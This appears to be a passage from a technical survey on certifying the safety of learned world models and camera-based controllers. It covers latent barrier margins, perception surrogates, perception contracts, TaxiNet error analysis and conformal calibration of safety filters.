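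Mootz and colleagues call two states indistinguishable if they look the same *under the controller in use*, so an input that controller never applies may still separate them. A hard tap on the brakes further back, for example, would have revealed the wet road in time. In linear systems, changing the input doesn't help, because if one input fails to separate two states, every input fails.

Learned encoders seldom remove all information about a variable from the latent state. If a little remains, the variable can in principle be estimated, but Mootz and colleagues do not establish how much time the estimate would need, or how low the noise would have to be, as the remaining information decreases.

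### A guarantee with two margins

When the defect is finite, a latent barrier can still say something about the physical system. Mootz and colleagues start from the model-error margin Lγ/α and add the defect to it. Their theorem makes three assumptions:

- The barrier φ meets the conditions for the model-error margin, with L, γ and α as before.
- At the reference state of every reachable fiber, φ does not overstate true safety: φ(z) ≤ h(x_z).
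- The fiber defect never exceeds a finite number D̄.

Any run that starts with φ ≥ −Lγ/α then satisfies, at every later time,

h(x) ≥ φ(z) − D(z) ≥ −(Lγ/α + D̄).

The proof starts from the model-error argument, which bounds φ below by −Lγ/α. The reference state on the current fiber is at least as safe as φ indicates, and the actual state is at most D(z) less safe than the reference.

The lower bound on h is negative, so the theorem permits some violation. To guarantee h ≥ 0, the designer has to subtract both margins from the barrier and recheck the barrier inequality for the shifted barrier.

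Subtracting the single worst value D̄ instead of D(z) makes the barrier more conservative at low speeds. For a car that never exceeds 20 m/s, D̄ is 16.7 m. Subtracting that from the dry-road barrier at every speed would keep the car at least 16.7 m from the obstacle even when it is barely moving. The speed-dependent defect D(z) = v²/24 falls to zero as the car slows to a stop, and subtracting it gives the wet-road barrier, d − v²/8.

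Better sensors do not recover safety-relevant information that the state leaves out. The box of possible states that Wu and colleagues put around their quadrotor shrinks as the state estimate improves. But a fiber, the set of situations that the encoder maps to the same state, depends on what the encoder discards, so it stays the same size even when every measurement is perfect.

### When the defect stays finite

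Suppose the hidden variables *contract*, meaning that two physical states with the same engineered history but different hidden values move closer together at a rate of at least a. Suppose also that the engineered state and the input can push the hidden variables at a rate of at most κ. The pull back towards zero grows with distance and exceeds the push beyond κ/a, so hidden values that start within V₀ of zero stay within V₀ + κ/a. Two states on a fiber are then at most 2(V₀ + κ/a) apart, and if h changes by at most L_V per unit of hidden distance, the defect is at most 2L_V(V₀ + κ/a).

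Mootz and colleagues try this on their two-variable system with b = 1 and ℓ = 0.5. The engineered state z is 0.5, so the barrier 1 − z is 0.5 throughout. The hidden variable starts between −0.5 and 0.8, and the results depend on a, the rate at which it contracts. The values in the table follow from their formula, with x₂ = 0 as the reference.

| Contraction rate a | Upper limit of x₂ | Fiber defect | Worst true safety | Barrier value |
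|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 2.5 | −2 | 0.5 |
| 0 or below | none | infinite | no limit | 0.5 |

At a = 0.8, the barrier overstates the worst case by 0.4, and the system is still safe. At a = 0.1, the hidden variable contracts, the defect is finite and the theorem applies, but the system can be badly unsafe. A finite defect helps only if the designer has enough margin to subtract it. The general formula is also loose. For a = 0.8, it gives 2 × 0.5 × (0.8 + 0.5/0.8) ≈ 1.4, more than three times the actual defect.

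For linear systems, Mootz and colleagues identify almost exactly when safety can be certified from the engineered state. The motion of a linear system splits into modes, each of which grows or decays at its own rate. Some modes are hidden, meaning they never affect the engineered state, directly or through other variables. If true safety does not depend on any hidden mode that grows, every barrier that meets the theorem's other conditions transfers with a finite margin. If it does depend on one, no continuous certificate exists.

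The result assumes that the visible part of the state stays bounded. Its negative half also assumes that the possible starting states include a small ball around a state whose safety does not grow without limit. The result does not cover modes that neither grow nor decay. The cart is an example because, once moving, it coasts at constant speed until it leaves the track.

This condition does not depend on the choice of controller, because two states on one fiber receive the same input and the difference between them evolves as if there were no controller. An engineer who has the system's equations can therefore check the condition before training anything.

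### Two kinds of cartpole encoder

Mootz and colleagues then estimated both margins for learned encoders. They trained 60 small networks to compress the cartpole's four variables to two, using recorded runs of an expert controller. All 60 learned to predict the latent motion and to imitate the expert. The 30 plain encoders had only these two tasks. The other 30, the *safety-readout* encoders, also had to produce a latent from which a linear function could recover the cart's position, on which safety depends.

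Both kinds of encoder imitated the expert equally well, but the typical error in recovering the cart's position was 0.139 m for the plain encoders and 0.006 m for the others.

The model error did not reveal this difference. It ranged from 0.23 to 2.27 for the plain encoders, with an average of 0.96, and from 0.38 to 3.49 for the safety-readout encoders, with an average of 1.29. Choosing encoders by model error would, if anything, have favoured the plain ones. The estimated fiber defect separated the two groups completely, with a median of 0.803 for the plain encoders and 0.032 for the safety-readout ones. Since h runs from 1 at the centre of the track to 0 at its ends, a defect of 0.8 is most of its range. In the worst cases, a plain encoder gave almost the same latent to a cart near the centre and one about 1.5 m away.

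Mootz and colleagues next checked whether the sum of the two margins exceeded the barrier's highest value, in which case the bound guarantees safety nowhere and is vacuous. They excluded one plain encoder because it had let the cart leave the track. The estimated bound was vacuous for all 29 remaining plain encoders and non-vacuous for 29 of the 30 safety-readout encoders.

The second count depends on the barrier's rate α, which is a design choice, because the model-error margin is Lγ/α. The count was 3, 19, 29 and 30 at rates of 1, 2, 4 and 8, respectively. No rate made a plain encoder succeed, since α has no effect on the defect.

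The split in this comparison separates encoders whose latent might support a safety argument from those whose latent cannot support this one. It does not separate safe from unsafe behaviour, since all 59 encoders kept the cart on the track. The distinction matters because in the excluded encoder's failed run, the cart reached the end of the track while the barrier value was still 0.26.

These numbers are useful for diagnosing encoders but do not certify them. Mootz and colleagues estimated the defect in two ways and kept the larger value. One method compared visited states that had nearly equal latents, but such states may lie on neighbouring fibers rather than the same one. The other searched along one connected piece of a fiber, which can miss other pieces or stray into states the system never reaches. The model error was also estimated from samples. Mootz and colleagues deliberately judged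 the plain encoders harshly, subtracting the full defect even though the barrier's calibration had already allowed for the variation in safety among the visited states.

The defect improved, as expected, because the researchers trained those encoders to retain the variable that defines safety. The more useful finding is that model error did not reveal which encoders had lost that variable. Both the training and the diagnosis required the true cart position, which a robot that learns from camera images may not have. A designer who never thought of friction could not have trained a readout for it.

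### Why training discards it

Many world models learn by predicting their own next latent vector instead of the next image. An encoder that gave every image the same latent would make this prediction trivial, so designers add a term to the training objective that keeps the latents spread out. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (Toso, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) proves that the combined objective can reach its optimum even when the encoder discards every unstable mode of the system.

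The construction uses a linear system whose stable variables evolve independently of the unstable ones, and an encoder that keeps only the stable ones. Their next values depend only on themselves and the input, so prediction is exact, and rescaling them gives the required spread. Yet no controller that receives only these latents can stabilise the system. The proof shows that training can end this way, but doesn't show that it usually does.

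In experiments on a simulated cartpole with camera images, a linear controller designed from such a world model failed all ten trials. Toso and colleagues then added a training task in which a network had to reconstruct the actions in a sequence from its first and last latents, and the same kind of controller succeeded in all ten. Even without this task, planners that search over whole sequences of actions had succeeded in at least nine of ten trials. The ordinary model's encoder had evidently kept enough information to balance the pole, but not in a form the linear controller could use.

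For linear systems, perfect reconstruction of the actions requires the encoder to keep every direction in which the actions can move the state. But safety can also depend on things that no action can change. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) makes the related point that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in a variable needed to choose a safe action.

Mootz and colleagues found a clear case in their study of conservatism. They trained the world model of Toso and colleagues, including the action-reconstruction task, on images of a ball in a maze with one extra, randomly placed block. They then made 600 pairs of scenes that were identical except for the block's position, so that the same push was dangerous in one scene and safe in the other. The block was clearly visible in the images, but its position barely affected the latents. The two latents of a typical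 pair were about 0.001 per cent as far apart as latents from different pairs. The filter always made the same decision for both scenes in a pair. It refused the push in 484 pairs and accepted it in 116, even though the push would have caused a collision in one scene of each pair.

Pushing the ball does not move the block, so the theorem on reconstructing actions gives no reason to expect the encoder to keep information about the block. Adding the safety labels to the world model's training helped only a little, and the resulting filter distinguished 10 per cent of the pairs. A separate encoder trained only on the safety labels distinguished 86 per cent.

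This remedy works only for information that reaches the sensors. If two physical states produce the same observation, every encoder of that observation gives them the same latent.

### Wax, rice and an ordinary camera

*What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025, revised 2026) uses robot tasks built around variables that an ordinary colour camera registers poorly. It distinguishes two problems. In an *estimation gap*, the observations do not reveal whether the system is safe now. In a *prediction gap*, the model cannot forecast a failure from the observations, although they reveal it once it has happened.

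A simulated vehicle on a hot plate illustrates the estimation gap. The vehicle must not overheat, but the colour image shows a burn only after it has left the plate. A filter that also received infrared images drove the vehicle off the plate in time, while the colour-only filter kept it there until it burned. In the world model learned from colour images, driving off could lead to an image of a burnt vehicle and staying put never did, so staying put avoided the failure set as the filter's latent represented it.

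In a hardware test, a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hot plate and had to lift it before the wax overheated. Melting is partly visible in colour images, but infrared shows temperature much more clearly. The filter that used only colour images failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials, while the filter that also used infrared lifted it in all 20.

Kim and colleagues detect such a gap before deployment by estimating the *mutual information* between an observation and the safety label, as a share of the total uncertainty about the label. A value of 0 means the observation provides no information about safety, and 1 means it fully determines the label. For the wax, the estimate was 0.221 for colour images and 0.801 for infrared. Classification accuracy showed the gap less clearly, at 87 per cent for colour and 97 per cent for infrared, because a classifier can score well by getting the many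 easy cases right.

The estimate is a lower bound that depends on how well a simple classifier performs on the encoder's output, so a low value may reflect a poor classifier. For the wax, it was based on 40 recorded trajectories, only four of which were for the final evaluation. As Mootz and colleagues note, the estimate also doesn't account for how the missing variable behaves over time, which determines whether a finite margin can cover it.

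To address the estimation gap, Kim and colleagues used infrared images only in training. The world model received colour images but had to reconstruct both colour and infrared ones. With the resulting filter and only a colour camera, the robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials.

With infrared training, the colour-only model's mutual information was 0.15, no better than before, as expected with the same camera, but the model predicted the effects of actions better. Lifting the pan lowers the risk at any temperature, so the filter could choose the right action without knowing how hot the wax was. However, it often interrupted the heating much earlier than necessary. On an infrared brightness scale where 0.75 counted as failure, it intervened at 0.52 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.21, compared with an average of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.07 for the filter with an infrared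 camera.

In the prediction-gap experiment, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. A colour camera can show a spill but not what is inside the bottle, whereas a touch sensor gives some indication of the contents. The two world models predicted spills almost equally well on a standard overall score (F1), at 0.988 with the camera alone and 0.991 with touch. When their predictions disagreed, the colour-only model predicted a safe outcome but the rice spilled in 39 per cent of cases, compared with 25 per cent for the model with touch.

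Kim and colleagues left this world model unchanged and made the filter more cautious. The filter steps in when the predicted probability of failure exceeds a threshold, which they set using 50 recorded spills, aiming to let through about 12 per cent of the motions that cause a spill. The threshold was 0.24 with touch but 0.02 with the camera alone, because the camera-only model had assigned very low probabilities to many real spills.

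With a full bottle, each filter let the robot pour in 7 of 50 trials, close to the target rate. With an empty bottle, where pouring is harmless, the filter with touch allowed it in 60 per cent of trials and the colour-only filter in 18 per cent. The cautious threshold reduced spills to the intended rate, but the camera could not show which bottles were empty, so the colour-only filter also blocked most of the harmless pours.

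## Controllers that see through a camera

The braking example has so far assumed that the controller is given the true distance to the obstacle, 40 m. A car with a camera has to estimate that distance, usually with a neural network that processes each image, so any proof about distance depends on how accurate the estimate is.

Designers still define safety over distance and speed because nobody can define it over pixels. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, studied an aircraft that steers itself along a runway using greyscale images of 8 by 16 pixels. Two numbers, the distance from the centre line and the heading, are enough to express the requirement that the aircraft stay on the runway. Expressing it over the 128 pixels would require defining every pattern of brightness that looks like a runway. Cai, Fan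 and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, give the example of requiring a network to respond correctly to all images of a car 5 metres ahead. Those images vary with the weather, the car's appearance and everything else on the road, so the requirement has no precise mathematical meaning.

One pass through the control loop has five steps:

1. Scene: the car is in a state x, its distance and speed, in surroundings e, which include the light, the weather and the look of the obstacle.
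2. Image: the camera produces an image that depends on x and e.
3. Estimate: the network turns the image into an estimated distance.
4. Action: the controller chooses a braking command from the estimate and the speed.
5. Next state: the command and the laws of motion determine the next distance and speed.

Steps 2 and 3 together make up the encoder. Engineers have every weight of the network in step 3, the program for step 4 and the equations for step 5. For step 2 they have only samples, because no formula gives the image a real street will produce. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) treats perception as well as sensing as a black box, and handles validation in a new environment as a separate problem.

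### How much error the margin absorbs

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s, its speedometer is exact, and the controller brakes fully as soon as the estimated distance to the obstacle falls to 40 m. If the network overestimates the distance by e metres, the car is 40 − e metres from the obstacle when it starts braking. It needs 33.3 m to stop, so it stops in time if e is at most 6.7 m. An underestimate only makes it brake early.

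The same margin has to cover delay. At 20 images a second, the car travels 1 m between images. If the network fails to detect the obstacle in six successive images, the car still has 34 m left when it brakes. After a seventh miss it has 33 m, which is too little.

Proving that the car is safe therefore requires showing that the network never overestimates by more than 6.7 m, or finding an argument that does not need such a bound. Researchers have tried replacing the camera with a model, bounding the estimation error, and treating the errors as random.

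### Replacing the camera with a generator

A *perception surrogate* is a model that replaces the camera and the scene during verification. Katz and colleagues used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network learns to produce images while another learns to tell them from real ones. Their generator takes the aircraft's position and heading, plus two latent variables for other differences between images taken from the same position, such as how visible the dashes of the centre line are. The generator and controller together form a single network that turns these four numbers into a steering command.

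Existing tools can bound the output of such a network over a whole range of inputs, so they can analyse every state in a grid cell, with every setting of the latents, at once. Katz and colleagues proved that, for every image the generator can produce, the aircraft stays on the runway and moves towards its centre.

The proof transfers to the real aircraft if, at each state, every real camera image leads the controller to a command that some generated image also leads to. The images may differ, since only the command moves the aircraft. Katz and colleagues measured how close the generator could come to each of its training images, pixel by pixel. A small distance makes a similar command likely but doesn't guarantee one, because a slight change to an image sometimes changes a network's output a lot. The 10,000 training images came from a flight simulator and a single 200-metre stretch of runway.

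Verification can also leave out some of the generator's latent settings. Katz and colleagues trained the generator with both latents between −1 and 1, but Cai and colleagues verified the same benchmark only for latents between −0.8 and 0.8. That range covers 64 per cent of the possible settings of the two latents.

### The emergency-braking benchmark

Cai and colleagues also introduced a harder test, in which a car must stop before a stationary vehicle. They divided distances up to 60 m and speeds up to 30 m/s into 10,000 cells, each 0.6 m by 0.3 m/s. The controller received a generated image 20 times a second.

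When Cai and colleagues analysed one step at a time, they could not prove any cell safe. Even a car that started about 60 m away and almost stationary could creep forward in the model until it crashed, as happened on the earlier braking grid without a separate cell for stopped cars. They reduced the problem by joining several passes through the loop into one large network and bounding them together. With three passes, they verified 2,669 cells. Simulations found crashes in another 3,463, and the remaining 3,868 were undecided.

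At 10 images a second instead of 20, only 7.4 per cent of cells remained undecided, although the car performed slightly worse. The car moved further between steps, so the abstraction lost less precision relative to the motion. The number of undecided cells thus largely reflects the verification method.

In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) used the same GAN and verified 6,536 cells of the greyscale benchmark and falsified the other 3,464. A falsified cell contains at least one starting point that leads to a crash, though other points in it may be safe. Their procedure first samples starting points in each cell to look for a crash. If it finds none, it bounds the states the car can reach, splitting the cell into smaller pieces where the bounds are too loose. For cells still unresolved, it works backwards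 from the collision to show that the car cannot get there from any state it might have reached.

They also built a new kind of surrogate, a world model in which each latent is a physical quantity. The GAN for this benchmark has four latents, each between −0.01 and 0.01, and nobody can say what weather or lighting that range corresponds to. The colour version of the world model has just one latent, the altitude of the sun, which ranges from 0° to 90°. A verified cell therefore means something a person can check, namely that the modelled car stops in time from every state in the cell, whatever the sun's altitude. The verifier allows the altitude to change freely from one image to the next, so the result covers any sequence of altitudes.

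Akinwande and colleagues compared each surrogate's images with held-out images from a driving simulator. In the table, pixel error is the root mean square error, with the full range of brightness set to 1. Structural similarity is 1 for identical images.

| Surrogate | Parameters | Pixel error | Structural similarity | Verified / falsified / unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale GAN | 430,000 | 0.186 | 0.449 | 6,536 / 3,464 / 0 |
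| Greyscale world model | 30,000 | 0.167 | 0.713 | not reported |
| Colour GAN | 3,860,000 | 0.191 | 0.489 | too large for memory |
| Colour world model | 29,000 | 0.118 | 0.823 | 4,677 / 3,498 / 1,825 |

The only complete result is for the surrogate with the lowest structural similarity. Akinwande and colleagues report that the GANs reproduce the scene's average brightness but not its structure. The colour world model is much closer to the simulator. The procedure resolved over 80 per cent of that model's cells in 550 GPU-hours, but had not yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 unresolved cells. Akinwande and colleagues estimate that a full verification would take about 3,600 GPU-hours.

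The camera image can make a difference in only about 2,900 of these cells. The benchmark car slows at 2.53 m/s² with no braking and at 7.93 m/s² with full braking. These figures imply that about 3,300 cells contain a starting point from which even immediate full braking fails, and that in about 3,800 others the car stops in time even if the controller never brakes.

In the greyscale benchmark, the procedure verified about 2,750 of those cells, so the controller does well on the GAN's images. The headline figure makes the colour result look more complete than it is. Cells whose outcome does not depend on the camera should be the easiest to resolve, so almost all the unresolved cells are probably among the 2,900. If so, the procedure has resolved about 1,100 of those 2,900, or fewer than 40 per cent.

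Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee relates the surrogate to the camera it replaces. Their evidence that the surrogate matches the camera is an average over simulated images from one virtual town, but transferring the proof to the camera requires coverage at every state. The surrogate also does not model rain, a dirty lens or an obstacle of a different shape, so the proof does not apply to these conditions.

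Verification also influenced the choice of perception network. The colour result is for a convolutional network with a mean distance error of 0.384 m. A larger network that uses attention, the mechanism behind transformers, had a mean error of 0.166 m, but its output is harder to bound. In ten GPU-hours, the procedure verified 120 cells with the convolutional network and 10 with the attention network. A designer who wants a proof may therefore have to accept a less accurate network.

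If a scene is simple enough, the images can be bounded without a learned generator. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, treat an image as a set of cut-outs that move in known ways. For a two-link pendulum, each link is a cut-out that rotates with its joint. They calculate how bright or dark each pixel can become as the angles vary over a range, then pass those bounds through the controller and the equations of motion. The result is a true outer bound on where the system can go, which, they note, a learned generator may not provide. This bound depends on the image being made up of those cut-outs. That is the case in their three simulated tasks, where a program draws the picture from known shapes, but there is no such list of shapes for a street.

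### Bounding the estimation error

A designer can also leave images out of the proof and reason only about how wrong the estimate may be. A *perception contract* gives, for each state, a set of permitted estimates. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it by two conditions:

- Conformance: in every state of the invariant set and in all the surroundings considered, the network's estimate belongs to the permitted set.
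- Correctness: whichever permitted estimate the controller receives, the next state stays in the invariant set.

If correctness and conformance both hold, the system never leaves the invariant set, because the correctness condition covers every actual estimate. For the car that brakes fully at an estimated 40 m, the contract can permit any estimate up to 6.7 m too high at 20 m/s. The designer can prove correctness from the controller and the equations of motion, but conformance is a claim about real images.

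In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) built such sets for a simulated vehicle that had to stay in its lane. They divided the states into regions and, in each region, fitted a linear function from the true position to the network's estimate. They then found the largest ball of estimates around the fitted value that could not cause the controller to break the invariant. A program checker confirmed that the controller was safe for every estimate in the ball.

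This method proves that the system behaves correctly as long as the network's estimates stay inside the ball. The size of the ball is based on what the controller can tolerate, so the network's real errors may fall outside it. Hsieh and colleagues checked how often the estimates stayed inside, using simulated images of three types of straight road in daylight and at dawn. With the finest division into regions, more than 90 per cent of estimates fell inside the ball in several regions, but very few did in others.

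The lowest-scoring regions included the centre of the lane, where a car is safest. The invariant required that the tracking error never increase. When that error is zero, the smallest mistake in the estimate can increase it, so the permitted ball shrinks to almost nothing. A low score there is therefore due more to the strict invariant than to a dangerous network. Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading the scores as probabilities of safety, because they chose the test images themselves and real driving may produce a different mix.

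A contract can also help while the car is driving. The controller can compute which true states could have produced an estimate and act on the most dangerous of them. Miao and colleagues learned this reverse mapping from data and tried it in 45 simulated cruise-control scenarios in which the original system had violated safety. The corrected system stayed safe in 33, and completion time rose by only 2.8 per cent on average. They attribute the 12 remaining failures to a mapping that did not fully conform, so the true state could lie outside the computed set. Rain and fog can enlarge the errors, and in one of their images the network does not detect the vehicle ahead.

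In *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020) put the error bound into the barrier inequality. A barrier function is *measurement-robust* if some command satisfies the inequality by a wide enough margin that it still holds at the true state, wherever that state lies within the error bound. The required margin grows with the bound and with how sharply the terms of the inequality vary from state to state.

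For the car, let ĥ be the stopping margin calculated from the estimated distance, and let ε be the largest possible error in that distance. The true margin is at least ĥ − ε, so the filter's rule becomes

u ≤ a(k(ĥ − ε)/v − 1).

At an estimated distance of 40 m and a speed of 20 m/s, with k = 1 per second, the car must brake at 4 m/s² if ε is zero and at 4.6 m/s² if ε is 2 m. If ε is 6.7 m, it must brake at the full 6 m/s², and a larger ε would require more braking than the car can deliver. In general, the controller needs a further allowance that grows with the size of the command, because an error in the state can also cause an error in the command's predicted effect. The car does not need this allowance because its brakes work equally well at any distance.

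The theorem assumes that the true error never exceeds ε and that no two states produce the same camera image. A dry road and a wet road that looks dry violate the second assumption if friction is part of the state. Dean and colleagues also assume that the same state always produces the same image, so the lighting can change only if the state includes it.

Dean and colleagues tested the method on a simulated Segway whose pitch had to stay within limits. A regression model trained on 800 labelled images estimated the pitch and position. The Segway left the safe set with an ordinary barrier filter but stayed inside with the robust filter, which allowed for an error of 0.2. The largest error during the robust run was 0.201, slightly more than the guarantee assumes. The theorem also needs true upper bounds on how sharply the terms of the inequality vary, but they estimated these from a grid of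 samples.

Machine learning researchers usually report the average error, but this proof needs a bound on the error at every state. The convolutional network in the braking benchmark had a mean error of 0.384 m, far below the 6.7 m that the car can tolerate. But a network that was exact on 99 images and 38 m wrong on the hundredth would have almost the same mean.

### Treating errors as random

When no useful bound exists, engineers can estimate how often each error occurs and calculate the probability of an accident. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) did this in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* for TaxiNet, a network that Boeing uses in an experimental system for guiding aircraft along taxiways. TaxiNet takes a colour image of 360 by 200 pixels and estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line.

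Păsăreanu and colleagues divided positions into five classes and headings into three. They then ran TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled images and counted how often it reported each class for each true class. They divided each row of the resulting table, called a confusion matrix, by its total to get probabilities. In the proof, these probabilities replace both the camera and the network. For each true position, the model draws an estimate at random, the controller acts on it and the aircraft moves. A program called a probabilistic model checker then calculates the chance that the aircraft ever leaves the taxiway.

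They also added a runtime check on the network, using rules extracted from a separate set of images. The rules link patterns of activity in TaxiNet's inner layers to large errors. If an image triggers a rule, the system discards it and takes another, and after ten failures in a row it aborts. Of the 11,108 images, 9,125 passed.

In the table below, each entry gives the probability of an estimate without the check, followed by the probability among images that passed it.

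| True position | Far left | Near left | Centre | Near right | Far right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far left | 0.254 / 0.303 | 0.364 / 0.382 | 0.382 / 0.315 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Near left | 0.004 / 0.005 | 0.368 / 0.439 | 0.627 / 0.556 | 0.001 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Centre | 0 / 0 | 0.010 / 0.010 | 0.842 / 0.909 | 0.148 / 0.081 | 0 / 0 |
| Near right | 0 / 0 | 0.001 / 0.001 | 0.339 / 0.369 | 0.658 / 0.628 | 0.002 / 0.002 |
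| Far right | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0.240 / 0.232 | 0.404 / 0.346 | 0.356 / 0.422 |

TaxiNet almost never confuses left with right, but it often classifies an aircraft off to one side as being in the centre. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that this is because its training images mostly showed aircraft following the centre line. The check raised the accuracy of position estimates from 62 to 66 per cent and of heading estimates from 70 to 76 per cent, but position estimates became a little less accurate for aircraft slightly to the right.

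The check reduces risk by more than these accuracies suggest, because an aircraft has to go wrong several times in a row to leave the taxiway. In the published model, the shortest way off takes three moves, nearly always to the right. Without the check, an aircraft that starts on the centre line wrongly steers right with probability 0.266, then fails to turn back with probability 0.199, and fails again at the edge with probability 0.172. Multiplying these gives a calculated risk of about 0.9 per cent over three moves. With the check, the three probabilities are 0.237, 0.149 and 0.111, which reduces the calculated risk by more than half, to about 0.4 per cent.

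These figures describe a coarse model with five positions and three headings, and they are more useful for comparing designs than for predicting accidents. They also assume that the test images are representative and that the mix of images never changes. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals to allow for the limited number of images, but those intervals depend on the same assumptions.

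The model also treats errors in position and heading as independent, even though both estimates come from the same image. *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pre-trained Perception* (2026) reports a controlled study of a similar simplification, in which a shared disturbance corrupted several features of one observation. Its method keeps a set of possible states instead of a single best guess. The probability it assigned to the set stayed within 4.4 percentage points of the true value, but the set grew to as much as 4.6 times the necessary size. TaxiNet's controller keeps only one estimate, so it has no set that can grow to compensate for a false assumption of independence.

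### When errors come in runs

Multiplying the three probabilities is valid only if an error in one image doesn't make an error in the next more likely. This is doubtful for a camera on a moving vehicle, because successive images show almost the same scene, with the same low sun or wet tarmac, and whatever caused the first error is probably still there.

Suppose a single condition, such as glare, lasts for all three moves and causes the error at each one. The chance of all three errors can then be as high as the smallest of their three probabilities, which is 17 per cent without the check and 11 per cent with it. Each error is still as frequent as before, so the confusion matrix does not change. The same matrix therefore fits a risk of 0.9 per cent and one nearly twenty times as high. It also fits a risk below 0.9 per cent, if an error at one move makes an error at the next less likely.

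The braking car shows the same effect. Suppose its network fails to detect the obstacle in one image out of ten. If the misses are independent, the chance that the network misses the obstacle in all of the next seven images is one in ten million. If the misses occur because low sun blinds the camera for several seconds at a time, the chance is close to one in ten, because a network that misses the obstacle in the first image will usually miss it in the other six.

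Retaking the image has the same weakness. An image fails TaxiNet's check with probability 0.179, so if failures were independent, the probability of ten in a row would be about 3 in 100 million. But if the sun is shining into the lens, the next nine images will probably fail too, and the system could abort far more often than the model predicts. Aborting may be safe, but frequent stops on the taxiway would make the system of little practical use.

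The model can include some of this dependence. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) divides operation into scenarios, each with its own environmental conditions, and bounds the probability of error for any sequence of them, so it can represent a long period of bad light. Within a scenario, however, the distribution of estimates depends only on the current condition and the discretised state. If a smear on the lens is not among the listed conditions, it can still cause a run of errors that the model treats as independent.

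Proofs that use surrogates or contracts do not need to assume that errors are independent, because they allow the worst permitted image or estimate at every step. They therefore do not account for how rare a long run of bad estimates may be. To account for that rarity, an engineer has to measure how errors cluster, which requires recordings of whole journeys with the images in order. A set of 11,108 images treated as separate draws cannot show this clustering, however representative each image is.

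## What a probability in the guarantee refers to

The maker of the braking car might replace its formula with a learned safety filter and report that the filter is "95 per cent safe". That could mean any of four things:

- Per decision: when the driver proposes a hazardous command, the filter stops it with probability 95 per cent.
- Per trajectory: 95 per cent of journeys end without a collision.
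- Over draws of the calibration data: if engineers tuned the filter many times, each time on fresh data, 95 per cent of the resulting filters would meet their target.
- Confidence in the model: given the recordings from a new city, engineers are 95 per cent sure that the model behind the proof covers it.

Suppose the filter misses 5 per cent of hazardous commands, and each journey contains 20 such commands. If the misses are independent, the chance of at least one miss in a journey is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. If misses cluster in the same journeys, as they may in glare, the chance can be as low as 5 per cent. If no two misses fall in the same journey, the chance is 100 per cent. To keep the risk per journey at or below 5 per cent whatever the pattern, the filter can miss at most 0.25 per cent of hazardous commands.

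The 5 per cent is also a share of hazardous commands, not of all commands. If one command in a thousand is hazardous, a filter that accepts every command is still correct 99.9 per cent of the time.

### Conformal calibration

Engineers often set the per-decision figure by *conformal calibration*, which chooses a filter's threshold from examples of known hazards. The filter gives each proposed command a score, higher for more dangerous ones. To keep the chance of missing a hazard below δ:

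1. Train the encoder and the score, then freeze them.
2. Collect n hazardous commands that played no part in the training, and compute their scores.
3. Let k be δ(n + 1), rounded down, and set the threshold τ to the k-th smallest of these scores.
4. In use, refuse every command that scores τ or more.

With 19 hazards and δ = 5 per cent, k is 1, so the threshold is the lowest of the 19 scores. The filter misses a new hazard only if that hazard scores lower than all 19. If all 20 hazards are equally likely to have the lowest score, the chance of a miss is 1 in 20. In general, the chance is at most k/(n + 1), which is at most δ. With fewer than 19 hazards, k would be zero and the method could not guarantee a miss rate of at most 5 per cent.

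The argument depends on *exchangeability*. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) defines random variables as exchangeable if reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable. The new hazard must therefore come from the same source as the calibration hazards.

The guarantee holds even when the scores are random noise, but the results are then useless (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021, *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*). A car filter with random scores would stop 95 per cent of hazardous commands because it would stop about 95 per cent of all commands.

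The bound is also *marginal*, meaning that it averages over the calibration data as well as the new hazard. An engineer, however, calibrates once and relies on that one result. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the performance of one fixed calibration follows a Beta distribution when the data are independent and the scores have no ties. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) notes that the usual guarantee controls only the mean of that distribution, while the tail gives the chance of an unlucky calibration set.

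With the 19 hazards, the chance that the finished filter misses more than a share x of hazards is (1 − x)¹⁹. The filter therefore has a 38 per cent chance of missing more than 5 per cent of hazards, and a 14 per cent chance of missing more than 10 per cent. An engineer who wants 95 per cent confidence that this particular filter misses at most 5 per cent needs 59 hazards, again with the lowest score as the threshold, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05.

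### How the new hazards come to differ

Cao and Bansal (2026) note in *When World Models Lie* that installing the filter can itself break exchangeability if the calibration data contain no recovery actions. For example, if a car's calibration journeys include no emergency stops, the car will get into situations those journeys did not contain once the filter starts to intervene.

Other people also react to what the car does. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) considers a pedestrian who behaves differently in front of a slow car and an accelerating one. The planner uses recorded pedestrians to decide how much room to leave. If the recorded pedestrians are predictable, the planner leaves less room and drives differently, and the recordings then no longer describe the pedestrians it will meet.

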